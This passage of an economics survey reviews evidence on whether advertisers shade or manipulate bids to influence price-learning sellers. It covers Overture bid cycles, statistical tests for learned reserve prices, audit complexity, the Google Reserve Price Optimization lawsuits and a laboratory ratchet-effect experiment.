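But minimizing swap regret does little to protect a learning seller. It limits the buyer to what they could get by openly committing to a strategy, and a buyer who commits to refusing every price above 0.2 already gets nearly all the surplus, since the seller's best response is to charge 0.2. The same limit does protect a learning buyer with changing valuations, because a seller who commits to a price in advance still has to leave the buyer an information rent.

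A learning seller benefits from committing to its pricing rule, whereas a seller who exploits a learning buyer makes no commitment and relies on the buyer's software to stay predictable. In the 1,200-round example, an advertiser who switched off the algorithm after round 600 would keep an average surplus of 300, and the seller would have given away 600 units without getting anything in return.

The seller must also be patient enough to wait for its revenue. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round in that example, all its revenue after round 600 would be worth less than 0.25 at the start, compared with about 25 from the best fixed price. Impatience in the exploiting party therefore protects the learner, whether the learner is the buyer or the seller. But a robust bidder can limit how much even a seller who does not discount can extract, while a learning seller has no comparable defence against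 a fully patient buyer with a fixed valuation.

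## Evidence on how real buyers respond

A buyer who pretends to have a lower valuation leaves the same record as a buyer who actually has it, so sales data alone cannot show how often buyers deceive a price-learning seller. Most evidence from real markets is therefore indirect. It comes mainly from online advertising, where the same firms bid against each other all day and software records every bid.

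### Bid cycles in search advertising

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied Overture, which auctioned the advertisements shown next to search results. Their data contain every bid in 1,000 leading keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. Overture mostly ran first-price auctions with payment per click, and advertisers could change their bids at any time.

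Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. If the first bids $0.60, the second bids $0.61 and takes the top position. The first cannot profitably regain the top, so it drops to the minimum bid of $0.05, which still buys second place. The second then needs to bid only $0.06 to stay on top, and the two outbid each other by a cent at a time until the price is back at $0.61. Many advertisers used automatic bidding software to do this, and the sawtooth pattern appears for most keywords in the data.

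Such cycles can cost the seller money. If there is one slot and the price spends equal time at each step, the average price in this example is about $0.33, compared with the $0.60 the winner would pay in a second-price auction with honest bids.

To estimate the loss in practice, Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its valuation for that week. They calculated what Overture would have earned from honest bids under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because it takes part.

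| Keywords | Average revenue with honest bidding, relative to actual revenue |
|---|---|
| At least 10 bidders on average | 1.07 |
| All keywords | 0.66 |

The authors emphasise the 7% gain on popular keywords because competition for valuable keywords was growing. The result for all keywords is in the opposite direction, but both figures are lower bounds. An advertiser with few rivals may never need to bid close to its valuation, and the method then assigns it a low valuation.

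These advertisers were strategic, but they were not deceiving a learning algorithm. Overture set prices from the current bids and a fixed minimum, so a lower bid saved money immediately. The bidding software also raised a bid by a cent whenever that won a better position, without accounting for the rival's response.

By 2005 Google and Yahoo had moved to auctions based on the second-price rule. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertiser for ten search terms about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. On both search engines, the median time before the top advertiser changed was 14 minutes, too short for changes in valuations to be a likely cause. On Google, one site advertising a knee-pain study repeatedly regained first place for "arthritis" within about seven minutes of losing it. But a single advertiser held first place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. Edelman and Ostrovsky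 did not have the bids for this period, so they could not rule out technical causes for the changes.

Some advertisers in search auctions seem to bid to make their rivals' clicks more expensive. In an auction where each advertiser pays the next-highest bid, they can do this by bidding just below a competitor, a tactic called jamming. *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search* (Gabbard, Kulesza and colleagues, 2007) found significantly more jamming in real auctions than in models that draw bids independently at random. Jamming raises the seller's revenue in the short run, whereas a buyer who deceives a pricing algorithm tries to lower the price.

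### Testing whether today's bid moves tomorrow's price

Display advertisers often cannot see how an exchange sets its reserve prices, but they can experiment with their own bids. Lahaie, Munoz Medina and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, developed tests of whether an advertiser loses by bidding truthfully, either immediately or through later reserve prices.

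Suppose an advertiser runs such a test on many websites. It has no rivals, and its valuations on each site are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each site sets tomorrow's reserve at the fixed price that would have earned the most from today's bids. Today the advertiser multiplies all its bids by 1.2 on half of the sites and by 0.8 on the other half. Tomorrow it bids its true valuations on every site.

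| Today's bids | Tomorrow's learned reserve | Tomorrow's average surplus | Average surplus if the reserve stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too high | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| 20% too low | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.125 |

With a fixed reserve, today's bids make no difference to tomorrow's surplus. With a learned reserve, the advertiser does worse on the sites where it bid more. For n groups of auctions, the test statistic is

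(1/n) · Σ_j (β_j − 1) · ū_j,

where β_j is the factor by which the advertiser multiplied its earlier bids in group j and ū_j is its average surplus there on the later day. The expected value is zero if past bids have no effect. In the example it is −0.01. A positive value would suggest a different practice, in which the exchange invites an advertiser to fewer auctions after it has bid low.

Lahaie and colleagues found that many natural versions of this experiment fail. One mistake is to add a fixed amount to each bid instead of scaling all bids by the same factor. If 88% of bids are 1 and 12% are 10, the best reserve is 10, which earns 1.2 per auction, compared with 1 for a reserve of 1. Adding 0.5 to every bid lowers the best reserve to 1.5, even though the bids are higher. Scaling always moves the best reserve in the same direction as the bids.

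The advertiser also has to group auctions the same way the seller does. If it raises a random half of its bids on each site and lowers the rest, the site calculates one reserve from the mixture. The next day's surplus is then unrelated to which bids the advertiser raised, so the test finds no effect even though the seller is learning. *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, a workshop version of the work, by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, notes that sellers often adjust reserves for other business reasons, which makes the effect of past bids harder to detect.

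Deng and Lahaie (2019) proved in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* that honest bidding is an advertiser's best long-term policy for every discount factor exactly when two conditions hold. Each auction must reward honest bidding when considered by itself, and the surplus an honest bidder expects today must not depend on its past bids. Reserves set from other bidders' bids can meet the second condition, but reserves learned from the bidder's own history usually cannot.

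The first condition needs its own test. Let x(b) be the probability of winning with a bid of b and p(b) the expected payment. Define û(b) = b·x(b) − p(b), which is the surplus the bidder would have if its bid were its true valuation. If the auction is truthful and α is a small percentage change in the bid, then

[û(v) − û((1−α)v)]/α ≤ v·x(v) ≤ [û((1+α)v) − û(v)]/α.

Suppose the valuation is 0.5, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and α is 10%. In a second-price auction, the three quantities are 0.2375, 0.25 and 0.2625, which satisfy the condition. In a first-price auction, û is zero at every bid because the winner pays what it bid. The outer quantities are both zero and the middle one is still 0.25, so the right-hand inequality fails. The advertiser can estimate all three quantities from its own wins and payments.

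Deng's *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments* (2020) gives detailed results for both tests, based on more than 20 million auction records from Google's exchange for one large advertiser over a week. Deng used the records to simulate a seller who sets reserves from the first day's bids and applies them for the next six days. In the simulation, the winner's payment also shifts gradually from the second-highest bid towards the winner's own bid. The table shows when the test for learned reserves detected them, and how much surplus the advertiser lost by distorting its bids on the first day.

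| Largest change to first-day bids | Weight on the winner's own bid at which the test succeeded | Average surplus lost on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 to 0.6 | 0.98% |
| 20% | 0 to 0.8 | 3.51% |
| 30% | 0 to 0.8 | 7.36% |

No version of the test worked when the weight reached 1, which makes the auction first-price. A bidder who bids its full valuation in a first-price auction earns no surplus at any reserve, so the test has nothing to measure. This limits the test's usefulness, because most large exchanges now run first-price auctions. An advertiser who shades its bids earns a surplus and could look for the same correlation, but Deng's experiment does not cover that case.

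The test for truthfulness within a single auction needed smaller bid changes. A 1% change was enough to detect a violation whenever the weight on the winner's own bid was 0.4 or more. A small advertiser would find either test harder, because it has fewer auctions over which to average out random variation.

Deng also measured how strongly an auction encourages dishonest bids, on a scale where a truthful auction scores 1 and a first-price auction scores 0. In simulations with real bid data, adding learned reserves to a second-price auction lowered its score from 1 to 0.8. A truthful auction that switched to first-price rules 20% of the time would have the same score. The learned reserves therefore gave bidders some incentive to shade their bids, but much less than a first-price auction would.

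These results show that a large advertiser could find out at modest cost whether an exchange learns from its bids, but not that advertisers run such tests or change their bids in response. The sellers were simulated, and the simulation treats the advertiser's recorded bids as its true valuations. If the advertiser was already shading its bids to keep reserves low, the data would not reveal it.

An auction can also fail such tests without learning from past bids. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) gives the example of a reserve set at 50% of the highest bid in the same auction. A bidder who offers $4 against a rival's $1 pays $2, and could pay less by bidding less. The price depends only on bids in the current auction, so evidence that an auction is untruthful is not by itself evidence that the seller is learning.

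### How much an outside audit would take

An auditor with direct access to the pricing software could submit any combination of bids and see the result, which an advertiser cannot do. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) calculates how many trials an auditor would need to test a single auction for incentive compatibility. The number needed to find one isolated violation can double with each additional bidder. With 30 bidders who can each bid only high or low, that is about a billion trials.

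It is far easier to tell a truthful auction from a substantially untruthful one. If the auditor only needs to detect rules that would have to change for at least a share ε of all bid combinations to become truthful, the number of trials grows roughly as n/ε for n bidders, and no method can do much better. For 30 bidders and ε = 1%, this is around 3,000 trials, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

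This gives some idea of how much work it would take to verify a seller's commitment to an announced rule, but only within one round. To check that yesterday's bids do not affect today's price, the auditor would also have to vary the bid history, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly.

### Google's Reserve Price Optimization in court

The best-known dispute about learned reserves concerns Reserve Price Optimization, a feature of Google's advertising exchange. A group of US states alleged that Google used advertisers' past bids to set individual reserves for them while leading them to believe they were bidding in an ordinary second-price auction. If that is true, advertisers who followed the usual advice to bid their true value helped raise their own prices.

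Advertisers made similar claims in a separate lawsuit, *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. A federal judge dismissed those claims in March 2024 (Castel, 2024). Castel held that the advertisers had described "purportedly false or misleading statements" by Google but no anticompetitive conduct that harmed users of its buying tool for small advertisers. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the ruling did not establish how the feature worked, whether it raised prices or how bidders responded.

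The advertisers' remaining claims concerned three other auction practices, including the unified pricing rules. Castel (2025), in *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, refused to let these claims proceed as a class action, partly because the proposed representative had used Google's tool for only about three months in 2016, before the pricing rules existed.

The states have a better chance of putting the question of misleading statements to a jury. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas ruled that 15 states could take their deceptive trade practices claims to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). A month later, the judge postponed the trial until there is a final judgment in the US Justice Department's case in Virginia, as Berg (2025) reported in *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas*. The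 Virginia judge has since ordered Google to change its conduct but declined to break up its advertising business, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.

The litigation also covers Google's Project Poirot, which lowered the bids that Google's buying tool for large advertisers placed on exchanges that did not appear to run true second-price auctions. The rival exchange OpenX (2025) alleges in its own complaint that the project did not target Google's exchange, despite that exchange's Reserve Price Optimization. Google has an interest in favouring its own exchange, so the alleged exception is weak evidence of how an independent buyer would respond to learned reserves. Lower bids on the other exchanges do not prove deception, because shading is the normal response to any auction in which winners pay more when they bid more.

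### Hidden productivity in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher assigns each person's private information and can therefore see when someone hides it. Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval used this method in 2011 to study the ratchet effect in a labour market. Firms in their experiment could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less, so productive workers had a reason to limit their output.

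Without competition, many workers held back. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers introduced competition, whether firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. A worker who has revealed high productivity can turn to another firm if the first one cuts pay, and a worker who pretends to be unproductive may lose the job to someone else.

The experiment is the most direct evidence here that people hide their type when it would be used against them. It also agrees with the theoretical results in which competition among buyers restores much of the seller's revenue. But its participants knew they faced a person who would react to their choices, while a shopper may not know that a price depends on past purchases. The car-loan studies of falsified data do not fill this gap, because they simulated the borrowers' lies instead of observing them.

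### Which assumptions the evidence supports

The theory assumes that buyers know the pricing algorithm. Large advertisers seem to know at least that their bids affect later floors. Alcobendas and colleagues reported that some use their market power to stop exchanges from computing floors with the same day's bids. An advertiser that wanted more detail could run the perturbation tests. But Google allegedly concealed its algorithm instead of announcing it and committing to it, and an advertiser that believed it was in an ordinary second-price auction would have had no reason to shade its bids.

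Evidence on patience is weaker, since none of these studies measures how much buyers discount later rounds. Nedelec and colleagues infer that large intermediaries enter enough auctions to be able to plan ahead, but this does not show that they do. Deng points out that exchanges would struggle to estimate advertisers' discount factors, because most advertisers bid through intermediaries that do not know those factors either. This is a practical problem for every defence that needs an upper limit on the buyer's patience.

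The assumption that buyers find the best long-term plan has the least support. Overture's bidding software reacted within minutes, but only to the current bids. In the study of Bing that Braverman and colleagues cite, most bidders behaved much like no-regret algorithms. These algorithms take prices as given, so they ignore that a low bid can reduce later reserve prices. Such software may shade its bids when that is immediately profitable, but it would discover the long-term benefit of deception only by accident.

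Reserve prices raised revenue in experiments at Yahoo and another large publisher, so buyers had evidently not cancelled the whole benefit. However, comparing auctions with and without learned reserves can miss deception if the same bidders take part in both. A bidder who lowers all its bids reduces revenue in both groups, so the difference between them may hardly change.

In a better experiment, the seller would promise a random group of bidders that their bids will never affect their own later prices, and would keep learning from the rest. If the first group then bid more for similar items, the difference would measure how much the others were shading their bids to influence the algorithm. The bidders would have to believe the promise, and the experiment would have to last long enough for them to adjust.
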